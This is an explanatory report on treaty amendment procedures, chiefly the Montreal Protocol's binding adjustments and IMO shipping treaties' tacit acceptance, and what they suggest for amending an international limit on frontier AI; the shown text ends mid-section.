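# Treaty procedures that tighten limits without unanimity or let states file opt-outs, and what they offer a frontier AI risk limit

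## How treaties are changed and whose consent a change needs

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state, or an organisation such as the European Union, becomes a party to a treaty by consenting to be bound, usually through ratification, in which the government confirms its signature after getting any approval its constitution requires. Many treaties contain numbers, such as the tonnes of a chemical that a country may produce or the number of whales its ships may catch. Negotiators base these numbers on what is known at the time, and knowledge later improves. But the parties need a new agreement to change a number, and a state that consented to the old limit has not consented to a stricter one.

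A treaty's limits can need tightening soon after governments agree to them. In September 1987, governments signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Less than three years later, on 29 June 1990, the parties adopted further cuts in London, and those took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

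A treaty limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable artificial intelligence systems of the time, would face the same difficulty, probably more severely. Treaty drafters have already found several ways around it. Under the Montreal Protocol, some changes bind even the parties that voted against them. Under the main shipping treaties, a government that doesn't respond to a proposed change is counted as accepting it. In civil aviation, states may file a notice that their own rules differ from the international standard. All three are departures from a common set of default rules.

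### The default rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, supplies rules for changing treaties that have none of their own. Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, whoever proposes an amendment to a multilateral treaty must notify all the contracting states, each of which has the right to help decide what to do about the proposal and to help negotiate any amendment. The amendment binds only the states that join it, and a party that stays out keeps its old rights and obligations.

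Suppose states A, B and C have each promised to emit no more than 100 units of some pollutant, and A and B agree to lower the limit to 50, but C declines. The limit is now 50 between A and B, and still 100 between C and either of them. If D joins the treaty later without stating a different intention, Article 40 makes it a party to the amended treaty in its dealings with A and B, and to the unamended treaty in its dealings with C. This works reasonably well for obligations that run from one state to another, such as a tariff or a right of passage. But a factory in A can't emit 50 units towards B and 100 towards C, so in practice A and B have to cut their emissions to 50 while C can still emit up to 100.

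Article 41 covers the narrower case in which two or more parties change the treaty only among themselves. They may do so if the treaty permits it. If the treaty is silent, they may do so only if the change leaves the other parties' rights and obligations untouched and does not undercut the purpose of the treaty as a whole, and they must tell the others what they intend. A legal commentary, *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, explains that an amendment aims to alter the treaty for all the parties, while a modification under Article 41 alters it only between some of them. The commentary adds that this distinction is clear in theory but hard to draw in practice. For a treaty that limits something dangerous, Article 41 seems more useful to a group that wants to tighten the limit than to one that wants to relax it, since relaxing the limit among some parties would probably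 defeat the treaty's purpose.

Under the default rules, therefore, nobody can impose a stricter limit on an unwilling party. But Article 40 applies only "[u]nless the treaty otherwise provides", and a state that ratifies a treaty with a different amendment clause consents to that clause in advance. Every procedure in the later sections depends on such advance consent.

### Adoption, entry into force and coverage

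Treaty amendment clauses vary, but they all settle the same few questions. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a practical guide for governments, lists them in order: who may propose an amendment, who circulates it, who adopts it, how parties consent to it, when it enters into force and whom it then binds. Three of these questions matter most.

Adoption fixes the text of a change but does not yet bind any state to it. A treaty may require consensus for adoption or allow a vote. Under the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment. Many treaties that allow a vote also require the parties to seek consensus first. Votes are then rare, but negotiators still consider how a vote would go when they bargain.

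A change enters into force when it becomes binding on the parties it covers. Under explicit acceptance, this happens only after enough parties have accepted the change. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, requires acceptance by three-fourths of its parties, followed by a 90-day wait. Under tacit acceptance, the change takes effect after a set period unless enough parties formally object. The two rules can give opposite results from the same facts, because governments that never respond count against the change under explicit acceptance and in favour of it under tacit acceptance.

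When an amendment needs acceptance by a fraction of a treaty's parties, such as two-thirds, the number required can keep rising if more states join during a slow ratification. This is because the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official records for hundreds of treaties, calculates the fraction from the current number of parties rather than the number at adoption. The *Treaty Handbook* traces this "current time approach" back to at least 1973. If a treaty has 90 parties when they adopt an amendment, 60 acceptances are enough, but if 30 more states join before the amendment has enough acceptances, it needs 80.

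Coverage is the set of parties that a change binds once it is in force. A change may bind only the parties that accepted it, all except those that objected, or every party. Some treaties are harsher and treat a party that refuses the change as having left. From here on, "opt-out" means any legal way for a party to stay in the treaty but avoid a particular new obligation.

The three parts have to be read together. Adopting a change by majority vote barely reduces a state's sovereignty if the change can bind that state only after it ratifies. A consensus rule for adoption gives each state a veto over the text but does not make any state ratify it afterwards.

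### What states trade when they choose a procedure

*Treaty amendment procedures* (2023), by the Laval University political scientists Bélanger and Morin, describes the choice between such clauses as a trade-off among control, adaptability and flexibility. Control is a single state's power over changes to the treaty. Adaptability is how easily a state can get a change it wants. Flexibility is how easily a state can get a dispensation, so that different parties have different commitments.

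This reasoning draws on an older argument about voting by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Unanimity protects each member completely, but it makes every decision hard to reach because any member can hold out, and some agreements that would have benefited everybody are never made. The difficulty rises steeply with the number of members. A large group therefore has a reason to give up the veto, but its members will want something in return, usually an opt-out. A state with an opt-out can no longer block the others, so it gives up control over what the treaty says, but it keeps the power of consent because it can exempt itself.

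Opt-outs have their own drawback, because they leave states bound by different versions of the treaty. Bélanger and Morin measure this by counting pairs of states. A treaty among six states contains 15 pairs. If one state opts out of an amendment, five pairs remain under the old text, and if two opt out, nine do, which is already a majority. Their real-world case is the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, whose parties had added 20 substances to the original list of 12. By their count, Australia had accepted none of the 20, India eight and China 11.

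Counting pairs of states is a fair measure for obligations that states owe one another separately, but it can mislead when the hazard is shared. One state that opts out of a treaty with 100 parties affects only 2 percent of the pairs, yet if that state carries out half of the dangerous activity, the amendment does not cover that half. A limit on frontier AI would have this problem because only a few countries can build such systems.

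### Four families of procedure

Bélanger and Morin read 691 environmental treaties, each among three or more states and signed between 1857 and 2015, to find out which trade-offs states make in their amendment rules. Just under half of the treaties (335) included such rules. These 335 had 491 amendment procedures, because a treaty may have one procedure for its main text and another for its annexes, which usually contain the lists and numbers.

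The researchers then coded each procedure for adoption, entry into force and coverage. Each part could take five values, including silence, which they interpreted in light of the Vienna Convention. Excluding treaties silent on all three parts, this gives 124 possible combinations, of which states had used 52. They merged combinations that differed only in detail and dropped those that were both unused and implausible, which left four families.

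Under a *hard veto* procedure, a change needs every party's consent and then binds them all. The 2013 agreement on oil pollution in the Arctic is typical. All parties must agree to an amendment in writing, and it takes effect 120 days after the last of them reports that it has completed its domestic procedures.

Under a *soft veto*, any party can block the adoption of an amendment, but once it is adopted, the others can go ahead without a party that fails to ratify. The treaty on plant genetic resources for food and agriculture, for example, requires consensus to adopt an amendment, which enters into force once two-thirds of the parties have ratified it and binds only those that have. This encourages what the literature calls empty promises, where a government joins the consensus to avoid being seen blocking an amendment, knowing that it will never ratify it.

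*Soft majority* procedures also remove the veto at adoption but keep the opt-out. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, three-fourths of the parties present can adopt an amendment if consensus fails. The amendment enters into force after three-fourths of all parties accept it, and it binds only those that accept.

*Hard majority* procedures remove both protections. A majority decides, and a party can avoid the change only by leaving the treaty. In 14 of the 30 cases the exit is automatic. In the other 16, an objecting state that does nothing ends up with an obligation to which it never agreed. The 2006 tropical timber agreement is one of the 14. It uses a weighted majority, which counts some quantity as well as the number of states. Producing and consuming countries each hold 1,000 votes as a group, distributed partly by share of the timber market. An amendment needs two-thirds of the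 producers' votes and 60 percent of the consumers' votes, from at least half of the members on each side. It then enters into force after acceptance by two-thirds of the members in each group, holding 75 percent of that group's votes. A member that has still not accepted 90 days later ceases to be a party.

| Family | Who can stop a change for everyone | Can a party stay in and escape the change? | Procedures | Share | Amendments per treaty (average) | Parties (median) |
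|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Any party | No | 166 | 33.8% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Any party, at adoption only | Yes | 100 | 20.4% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | A large enough minority | Yes | 193 | 39.3% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | A large enough minority | No | 30 | 6.1% | 1.40 | 30 |

(Two of the 491 procedures had wording too unclear to classify.)

More than half of the procedures therefore still give each party some kind of veto. Bélanger and Morin found no shift over time towards the looser designs, and the median treaty in every family dates from 1993 or 1994. More treaties now have some amendment procedure, however. Treaties with any such procedure average 1.42 amendments, against 0.10 for those without one.

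The averages don't show how well each design works. Soft majority treaties average three times as many amendments as hard veto treaties, but this is a correlation, and several other things vary along with the procedure. Soft majority treaties have nearly five times as many parties. They also more often concern annexes, and an annex that lists species or chemicals is likely to need frequent additions whatever the voting rule. States that expect to revise a treaty often will presumably write an easier procedure into it, in which case the expectation explains both the procedure and the amendments. Treaties with a soft veto, which on paper is the easier rule, have had fewer amendments than those with a hard veto, which is hard to explain if the procedure determines how often treaties are amended. The averages also count every amendment equally, whether it corrects an annex or halves a quota.

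The sample is another reason for caution. Its 691 treaties are environmental, and although a few cover nuclear testing and nuclear weapons, most deal with matters like fish stocks, rivers and pollution. Few concern a technology that the leading military powers regard as central to their position, and those powers tend to belong to treaties with a hard veto.

This report's main procedures fit the grid only roughly. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments belong with hard majority, since a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the other parties binds everyone. But adjustments apply only to substances the Protocol already lists, and adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that accept it. Tacit acceptance in shipping is closest to soft majority, except that silence counts as consent and enough objectors, measured by their number or by the size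 of their merchant fleets, can stop the change for everyone. Aviation standards also resemble soft majority, but an elected council adopts them for all members, and a state that files a difference reports that it departs from the standard but does not stop it from taking effect.

The Montreal case also does not fit well with one of the survey's conclusions. Bélanger and Morin write that procedures able to bind a state without its consent mostly concern minor matters or go unused. Their examples of treaties with strong clauses that nobody has ever invoked include the Abidjan Convention on the West and Central African coast and the treaty on a nuclear-weapon-free Africa. Yet *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, UNEP's official list, has many entries, and the Protocol's consolidated text records adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. These adjustments set the dates by which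 whole industries had to stop making their products. Binding majority decisions on serious matters are therefore rare but do exist, and how the ozone treaty came to have them deserves a closer look than a count of 491 procedures can give.

### Three forms of an AI limit

In this report, a *frontier AI risk limit* is an agreed ceiling on the most capable AI systems. The ceiling could take three forms. The examples that follow are illustrative and use round numbers.

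A limit on *training compute* caps the calculation used to make an AI system. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. For example, a limit might prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

A *capability* limit prohibits systems that can do a specified thing. For example, it could ban the release of any system that can guide a person without scientific training through making a biological weapon.

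A limit on the *probability of catastrophe* sets the level of risk that the parties will tolerate. For example, it could forbid anyone to run a system unless its developer can show that the chance it will cause a million deaths is below one in a million per year.

Compute limits go out of date in the most predictable way, because developers keep finding methods that get the same result from less calculation. If the calculation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years a ceiling of *L* allows systems that would have needed *L* × *g*^*t* at the start. If *g* were 2, a figure used here only for illustration, then after four years a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would allow systems that would once have needed 16 times as much. Slow procedures let the ceiling loosen further before a cut takes effect. The London cuts of 1990 took a little over eight months from adoption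 to entry into force, in which time the ceiling would loosen by a factor of about 1.6. Over a five-year ratification process, it would loosen by a factor of 32. Negotiators could write a schedule of cuts into the treaty from the start, but only if they can guess *g*. A compute limit may also need to rise if safeguards improve enough to make larger systems acceptable.

A capability limit is more stable than a compute limit, because a system that can help make a weapon is equally dangerous however much computation went into it. But parties can only prohibit the abilities they have thought of, so they will eventually want to add others. They will also have to replace the tests for these abilities as developers learn the tests or systems become too capable for them.

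The tolerated probability could in principle stay the same for decades, since it reflects how much risk people will accept and depends little on the state of the technology. But nobody can directly observe a one-in-a-million chance, so the limit's effect depends on the agreed method of estimating it. Changing that method can loosen or tighten the limit as much as changing the number would.

The ozone treaty already separates these kinds of revision. Under Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties can use the adjustment procedure to change either the limits on a listed substance or the substance's ozone-depleting potential, the factor that converts a kilogram of the chemical into a common measure of harm. Adding a new substance falls under a separate paragraph, whose procedure lets each party refuse. On that model, parties to an AI treaty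 could cut a compute ceiling, or revise the method for estimating a risk, by a vote that binds them all. Adding a newly recognised dangerous capability would bind each state only once that state accepted the change.

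## How the Montreal Protocol binds parties that vote against an adjustment

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by limiting chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and halons, which put out fires. An adjustment to these limits binds every party, and no government has to ratify it. The parties have apparently settled every adjustment by consensus, so no party has ever voted against one. The power to outvote a party may still matter, since governments know about it when they negotiate.

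### The procedure step by step

Article 2(9) of the Protocol sets out the adjustment procedure, which relies on scientific assessments made under Article 6. At least every four years, the parties reassess the controls using reports from panels of experts. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) recounts that the parties set up four panels at their first meeting and later merged two of them. Parties must base any adjustment on the Article 6 assessments, so they can't adjust a limit without a scientific review. But the experts don't have to recommend the change, and the parties decide how far to go.

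The treaty's secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus and may vote only "as a last resort".

After the parties adopt an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notifies them all. The adjustment enters into force six months after this notice, unless the parties chose another date. Because the six months run from the notice, which presumably went out in early September, the London adjustments of June 1990 did not bind anyone until March 1991. The UN notice of the 1997 adjustments applies the same rule.

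An adjustment therefore normally takes at least a year to enter into force after the proposal is circulated, and somewhat longer if the notice is sent late. The cuts usually start even later, on dates written into the adjustment, so that factories have time to change what they make.

### Two voting rules

The 1987 Protocol required a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and that majority had to represent at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Weighting the vote by consumption gave the heaviest users of CFCs the most influence.

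The drafters made it harder to cancel a cut than to add one. The original treaty scheduled a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1999. According to the original wording in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), that cut would apply unless a two-thirds majority representing at least two-thirds of consumption decided otherwise. A coalition with 55 percent of consumption could have tightened the limits but could not have used this clause to cancel the cut.

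In 1990 the parties removed the consumption test from the adjustment procedure (Ozone Secretariat, *The London Amendment (1990)*, 1990). An adjustment still needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, but this majority must now include a majority of the "Article 5 parties" and a majority of the other parties. Under the London text, Article 5 parties were developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person per year of the CFCs and halons on the original list.

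The amendment does not explain the new rule, but the circumstances suggest a reason. Industrialised countries used most of the CFCs, so the old test gave them most of the weight. Gallagher's legal study of the London revisions describes the meeting as setting the pattern for later environmental negotiations between rich and poor countries. Developing countries left with a promise of money as well as the new voting rule. They were probably more willing to join a treaty that could bind them by vote if they had a real say in the vote. Large consumers lost influence in exchange, and DeSombre notes that the change made it easier for the parties to act without the consent of some important states.

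The parties would probably have had to drop the consumption test eventually. Under later adjustments, industrialised countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had longer. By the late 1990s, developing countries would have accounted for nearly all the remaining consumption, and the countries that had already stopped would have had almost no voting weight. Any rule that weights votes by the activity a treaty is ending has this flaw.

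Suppose that 150 parties vote on an adjustment, of which 110 are developing countries and 40 are not. Abstentions don't count, because the rule covers only parties "present and voting". The adjustment has to pass all three tests:

| Test | Votes needed in favour | Votes against that are enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all 150 parties | 100 | 51 |
| Majority of the 110 developing countries | 56 | 55 |
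| Majority of the 40 other parties | 21 | 20 |

If all 110 developing countries and 20 of the 40 other parties vote in favour, the adjustment has 130 of 150 votes, or 87 percent. It still fails because it also needs a majority of those 40 parties.

The requirement for a separate majority of developing countries has no effect in this example. Even if all 40 other parties vote in favour, the adjustment needs 60 of the 110 developing countries to reach 100 votes, and 60 is already a majority. The two-thirds rule guarantees this majority whenever developing countries outnumber the others by more than two to one, so the double majority then mainly protects the industrialised countries.

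The old rule would have protected a different minority, the largest consumers. If five of the 40 industrialised countries accounted for 55 percent of consumption, they could have blocked any adjustment alone. Under the 1990 rule, they would need 15 other industrialised countries to join them.

The new voting rule was part of an amendment, so it bound only the parties that ratified it. According to DeSombre, 136 of the Protocol's 170 parties had done so by September 1999. A contested vote in the 1990s could have started a dispute over which rule applied, but the parties never had to settle that question.

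### Where adjustments stop and amendments begin

The parties can adjust controls only on chemicals that the Protocol already lists. They can also adjust the factors used to compare those chemicals' harm to ozone or to the climate. Adding or removing a chemical requires an amendment under Article 2(10).

Amendments follow the rules of the Protocol's framework treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. DeSombre explains that a two-thirds majority can adopt an amendment for the parties to ratify, and that a state joining the Protocol later also takes on the amendments already in force.

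Parties have often adjusted and amended the Protocol at the same meeting, so the two procedures can be compared fairly directly. At London in 1990, they adjusted the limits on the original CFCs and halons and amended the Protocol to add ten more CFCs and two industrial solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The adjustments bound every party within nine months, but after nine years a fifth of the parties had still not ratified the amendment. By September 1999, 99 parties had ratified the amendment adopted at Copenhagen in 1992, and only 24 had ratified the one adopted at Montreal in 1997. Almost every annual meeting since 1991 has produced a decision on the ratification of amendments, according to a list kept by the Ozone Secretariat.

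The parties can use an amendment to bring a chemical under control and then tighten the limit by adjustment as often as they like. A party that refuses the amendment is presumably not bound by the later adjustments either, because it never accepted any control on that chemical.

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as substitutes for CFCs because they do less harm to ozone, followed this path. The Copenhagen Amendment brought them under control in 1992, and three years later the parties set the first dates for developing countries. Under *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, these countries had to hold their HCFC consumption at its 2015 level from 2016 and end it by 2040. This gave each country a reason to use more HCFCs up to 2015, because higher consumption that year would raise its ceiling until 2040.

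In September 2007, the parties adopted another adjustment, which brought the end date for developing countries forward by ten years, to 2030. The baseline is now average consumption in 2009 and 2010, so growth after 2010 no longer raises the ceiling. Between 2030 and 2040, these countries may still use an average of 2.5 percent of the baseline to service refrigerators and air conditioners that already exist in 2030. The change required no national ratification, even though it affected a growing industry in many countries.

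Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs, took much longer to bring under control. They don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Protocol did not list them, so limiting them required an amendment, and governments disagreed for years about whether to negotiate one. A negotiating document from the Ozone Secretariat combines four separate proposals. *World could agree to HFC phase down in 2016*, an article in the trade magazine PHCPPros, reports that governments dropped their objections to forming a negotiating group only at a meeting in Dubai, the year before they agreed on the amendment.

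The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. Its schedule for most industrialised countries starts with a 10 percent cut in 2019 and reaches 85 percent in 2036. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine were among the 22 that had not.

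Late ratification has also reopened questions about individual countries' schedules. The amendment entered into force for Azerbaijan only in 2026, and that July Azerbaijan asked the other parties to consider how a more lenient HFC schedule applied to it. Canada replied that countries had originally placed themselves on the lenient schedule, without any objective test of who belonged there.

The procedure explains only part of the difference between the 2007 HCFC adjustment and the 2016 Kigali Amendment. The adjustment brought forward the end of a phase-out that governments had already accepted, while the amendment gave an ozone treaty a new role in climate policy, which would have been harder to agree on under any rule. But ten years after Kigali, 22 parties have no obligation to limit HFCs, whereas an adjustment would have bound every party.

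Parties cannot use an adjustment to limit nitrous oxide, a gas released mainly by agriculture, because it is not on any of the Protocol's lists. At a meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, Lesotho called it the last ozone-depleting substance without controls and asked only for a scientific and technical assessment. Lesotho then withdrew the request so that African countries could discuss it further. Bahrain, supported by six other governments, argued that many developing countries depend on agriculture and that another treaty should deal with the gas.

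### What the seven adjustments changed

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, five of them in the 1990s. The table compares the successive texts and leaves out many interim steps. Unless otherwise noted, dates are for industrialised countries. Methyl bromide is a pesticide.

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | CFCs: a full phase-out by 2000 instead of a 50% cut by 1999. Halons: a full phase-out by 2000 instead of a freeze |
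| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Earlier phase-outs: CFCs and carbon tetrachloride by 1996 instead of 2000, halons by 1994 instead of 2000, methyl chloroform by 1996 instead of 2005 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Methyl bromide: phase-out by 2010. HCFCs: a slightly lower ceiling. Developing countries: first HCFC and methyl bromide limits |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Methyl bromide: phase-out by 2005 instead of 2010, and by 2015 in developing countries |
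| Beijing, November–December 1999 | End dates for the production that industrialised countries could continue in order to supply developing countries: 2010 for CFCs and halons, 2015 for methyl bromide |
| Montreal, September 2007 | HCFCs in developing countries: phase-out by 2030 instead of 2040 |
| Quito, November 2018 | HCFCs: apparently a longer list of uses allowed after the phase-out |

The early changes to the limits were large. In September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1999, and by November 1992 they had agreed to end it by 1996. The London Amendment gave industrialised countries until 2005 to phase out methyl chloroform, and an adjustment two years later moved that deadline to 1996.

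The procedure can also loosen a limit. Under the 1995 adjustment, industrialised countries could use their small HCFC allowance after 2020 only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also permits its use for fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and aerosols for treating burns. The change probably dates from the 2018 adjustment, the only one after 2007, which came shortly before the 2020 deadline.

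### A vote that nobody has called

The best evidence on voting comes from a November 2025 dispute over who should represent the Eastern European group on the committee that examines breaches of the Protocol. The parties could not agree, which kept the final session going late into the night, according to the *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental meetings.

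The parties called an extraordinary meeting for the following July to settle the matter. Shortly beforehand, Megumi Seki, the head of the secretariat, said she hoped they would find consensus and avoid a vote. A vote "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The groups kept talking past the scheduled start of the meeting. Uzbekistan, which had offered its own candidate, then supported Azerbaijan's for the sake of consensus, and the parties approved the committee by acclamation.

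Seki was speaking about an election, but if no vote had ever taken place under the Protocol, no adjustment had gone to a vote either. This evidence is indirect because it rests on a reporter's summary of one official's remark. It fits the rule that parties vote on an adjustment only as a last resort.

The option of a vote can affect the bargaining even if no vote is held. Suppose one country opposes an earlier phase-out date. If every party had a veto, that country could demand large concessions in return for its agreement. To block the change under the adjustment rule, it needs a bloc of at least 20 of the 40 industrialised countries in the example above, or 51 of all 150 parties. If it can't find enough allies, its best option is to join the consensus in return for something the others can accept, such as a later date or an exemption. Some parties may therefore join a consensus only because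 they know they would lose a vote.

But the option to vote may stop being a credible threat if nobody uses it for almost four decades. If governments would rather hold an extra meeting than vote on a committee seat, they may be even less willing to outvote a large country over one of its industries. A small group of opponents could then have something close to a veto in practice. The committee dispute fits both interpretations, since the prospect of a vote may have pushed the parties towards a deal or merely embarrassed them.

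The list of adopted adjustments can't settle the question, since it leaves out proposals that governments weakened in private or never made because they expected opposition. A better test would compare the original proposals with the adopted texts and check whether objectors with enough allies to block a vote won larger concessions than those without.

### What made binding adjustments tolerable

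A government that accepts this procedure gives up its veto over future limits. Several other parts of the ozone regime made this less risky.

When negotiations began, nobody had a ready replacement for CFCs, and companies expected any replacement to be expensive. But some of the main producers went on to develop substitutes themselves. DeSombre attributes this partly to earlier US restrictions, which had already pushed companies to look for alternatives. During the talks, DuPont (the largest CFC manufacturer) and an American industry association came to support international limits because they expected stricter US law in any case and wanted their foreign competitors to face similar rules. Companies with substitutes to sell also stood to gain from foreign demand, so an earlier phase-out could benefit them.

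The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, to which mainly industrialised countries contribute. It pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. Developing countries also won the right to notify the secretariat if they have taken all practicable steps but can't comply because funding or technology transfer is inadequate. The parties must then decide what to do, and until they decide, nobody may start the procedure for breaches against that country.

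The Fund is now under strain. For 2024–2026, the parties approved a record $965 million, about half of it left over from earlier years. An expert panel then estimated that the Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations in November 2026. The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. If developing countries come to doubt that they will receive money to meet new obligations, they will probably be less willing to accept earlier dates by consensus.

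Under the London text, a developing country could delay compliance with each control by ten years, as long as its consumption stayed below a fixed amount per person. Many adjustments therefore bound every party legally but required nothing of most of them for another decade. The delay also gave companies time to develop substitutes and make them cheaper before poorer countries needed them.

**Exemptions.** The parties can allow continued production or use of most of the older chemicals for purposes they agree are essential, or "critical" in the case of methyl bromide. Unlike with an opt-out, a country can't grant itself an exemption. In 1992, the parties set up a process for reviewing applications for essential uses, and DeSombre reports that a number of applications were turned down. A wider exception lets countries use methyl bromide for quarantine or to treat goods before shipment without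 applying, and these uses don't count toward the limits. The parties grant exemptions through ordinary decisions rather than adjustments, and in 2006 a US court held that such decisions on methyl bromide were not enforceable as domestic law.

A government that declined to ratify could lose its legal suppliers or customers, because the Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-parties, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to them. The parties could exempt a non-party only if they found that it was fully complying anyway. Under the London Amendment, a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

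The parties can also restrict trade with members that break the rules. In November 2025, they suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trading HCFCs with other parties.

Under Article 19, a party may withdraw on one year's notice once it has been subject to the first CFC limits for four years. An adjustment takes effect six months after the depositary's notice, so a party that gave notice of withdrawal as soon as it heard of an adjustment would be bound by it for about six months. It would seldom have to make the new cuts in that time, since these usually start years later. But it would then face the trade bans as a non-party and, if it were a developing country, would probably lose its claim on the Fund. Even so, the right to leave reassures governments that they have not given up control permanently.

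Governments gave up their individual vetoes and in return got some protection against the costs of decisions they disliked. It is hard to say which protection mattered most, because most were in place by 1990 and nearly every party was subject to all of them at once. The later dates and the Fund probably mattered more to developing countries than the voting rule did. Substitutes probably mattered most to industrialised countries, because they received no money from the Fund and had to make the first cuts.

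### How much of the success the procedure explains

The ozone regime has largely achieved its purpose. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent. In 2000, DeSombre thought that large developing countries might refuse to give up these chemicals when their deadlines arrived, but this mostly did not happen.

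The best evidence that the procedure helped comes from comparing adjustments and amendments adopted at the same meetings. The same governments agreed to both, and the same funding and trade rules supported both. Adjustments bound every party in less than a year, while amendments took many years to bind most parties. DeSombre concludes that adjustments produced large changes faster than ratification would have allowed.

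But the benefit was probably smaller than those dates suggest. The first limits on the chemicals added at London began in 1993, or 2003 for developing countries with their ten-year delay, so a developing country that ratified as late as 2002 would have missed none of the reductions. Every amendment before Kigali was eventually ratified by 197 of the 198 parties. Almost nine-tenths of the parties ratified the Kigali Amendment within ten years, although no vote could bind them to it, which suggests that the rest of the regime did much to secure participation.

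DeSombre calls the treaty's experience remarkable and particular. CFCs are specific, artificial chemicals with a limited range of uses. Scientists could settle the main uncertainties fairly quickly, and some of the companies with the most to lose were able to sell the replacements. A voting rule can't create these conditions. Nitrous oxide shows what may happen without them, but the parties would also need an amendment to control it, so this case can't isolate the conditions' effect.

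A binding limit also doesn't guarantee that emissions will fall. Demand for banned CFCs supported a large black market in the 1990s. More recently, expert panels have found that atmospheric measurements imply 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes more emissions of HFC-23, an industrial gas, than reports and estimates can account for. The panels have not been able to explain the gap, and lowering a legal limit through an adjustment would not identify the source of unreported emissions.

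The procedure probably explains much of how quickly the parties turned agreement into obligations for everyone. It explains less about why they agreed so often. The parties have never outvoted a major producer and then expected it to shut down an industry, so the Protocol offers no evidence on this hardest case.

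## How shipping treaties treat silence as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, oversees more than 50 treaties. Two of them contain most of the rules that change often. SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, covers the construction, equipment and operation of ships. MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, limits what ships may release into the sea and the air. Under both, most technical changes bind every party that doesn't object in time. Governments accepted this arrangement in the early 1970s, after they had adopted a series of amendments and then failed to ratify them.

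### Six amendments that never took effect

Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, amendments needed positive acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*, an overview of how its treaties work. Across IMO's treaties, governments adopted seven groups of technical amendments between 1962 and 1973, and only one took effect, according to *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)* (Marciniak, 2022), a legal study by an official at Poland's foreign ministry.

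Governments had adopted the amendments by large majorities, but most never finished the paperwork at home. The number of acceptances needed to reach two-thirds also kept rising as more states joined. Governments eventually wrote a new convention, SOLAS 1974, that included all six sets of changes. It entered into force in 1980, 14 years after the first set was adopted.

IMO's legal and safety committees worked on a remedy from 1971 to 1973. Lawyers usually trace the idea of counting silence as consent to the 1944 civil aviation treaty. The committees thought that one standard clause for every IMO treaty would be impossible, so they drafted models for negotiators to adapt. Marciniak describes general agreement that silence should not be enough to change a treaty's basic articles. Some participants added that even a technical annex might occasionally warrant explicit acceptance, and the treaties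 still reflect both concerns.

Another difficulty was who would adopt the changes. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee was then open only to some member states, and a small committee whose decisions bound every party that stayed silent would have had a great deal of power. Under SOLAS 1974, every party may therefore take part and vote when the committee considers an amendment, even if it doesn't belong to IMO. IMO's members also agreed in October 1974 to open the committee to every member state.

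### From proposal to entry into force

i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces Article VIII of SOLAS, and the schedule to South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reproduces Article 16 of MARPOL. The two articles lay out nearly the same sequence. A party proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before the committee considers it. The committee adopts it by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. IMO then sends the adopted text to all parties, and a period for objections begins. If too few parties object, the amendment counts as accepted when that period ends, and it enters into force six months later.

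The differences are in the details:

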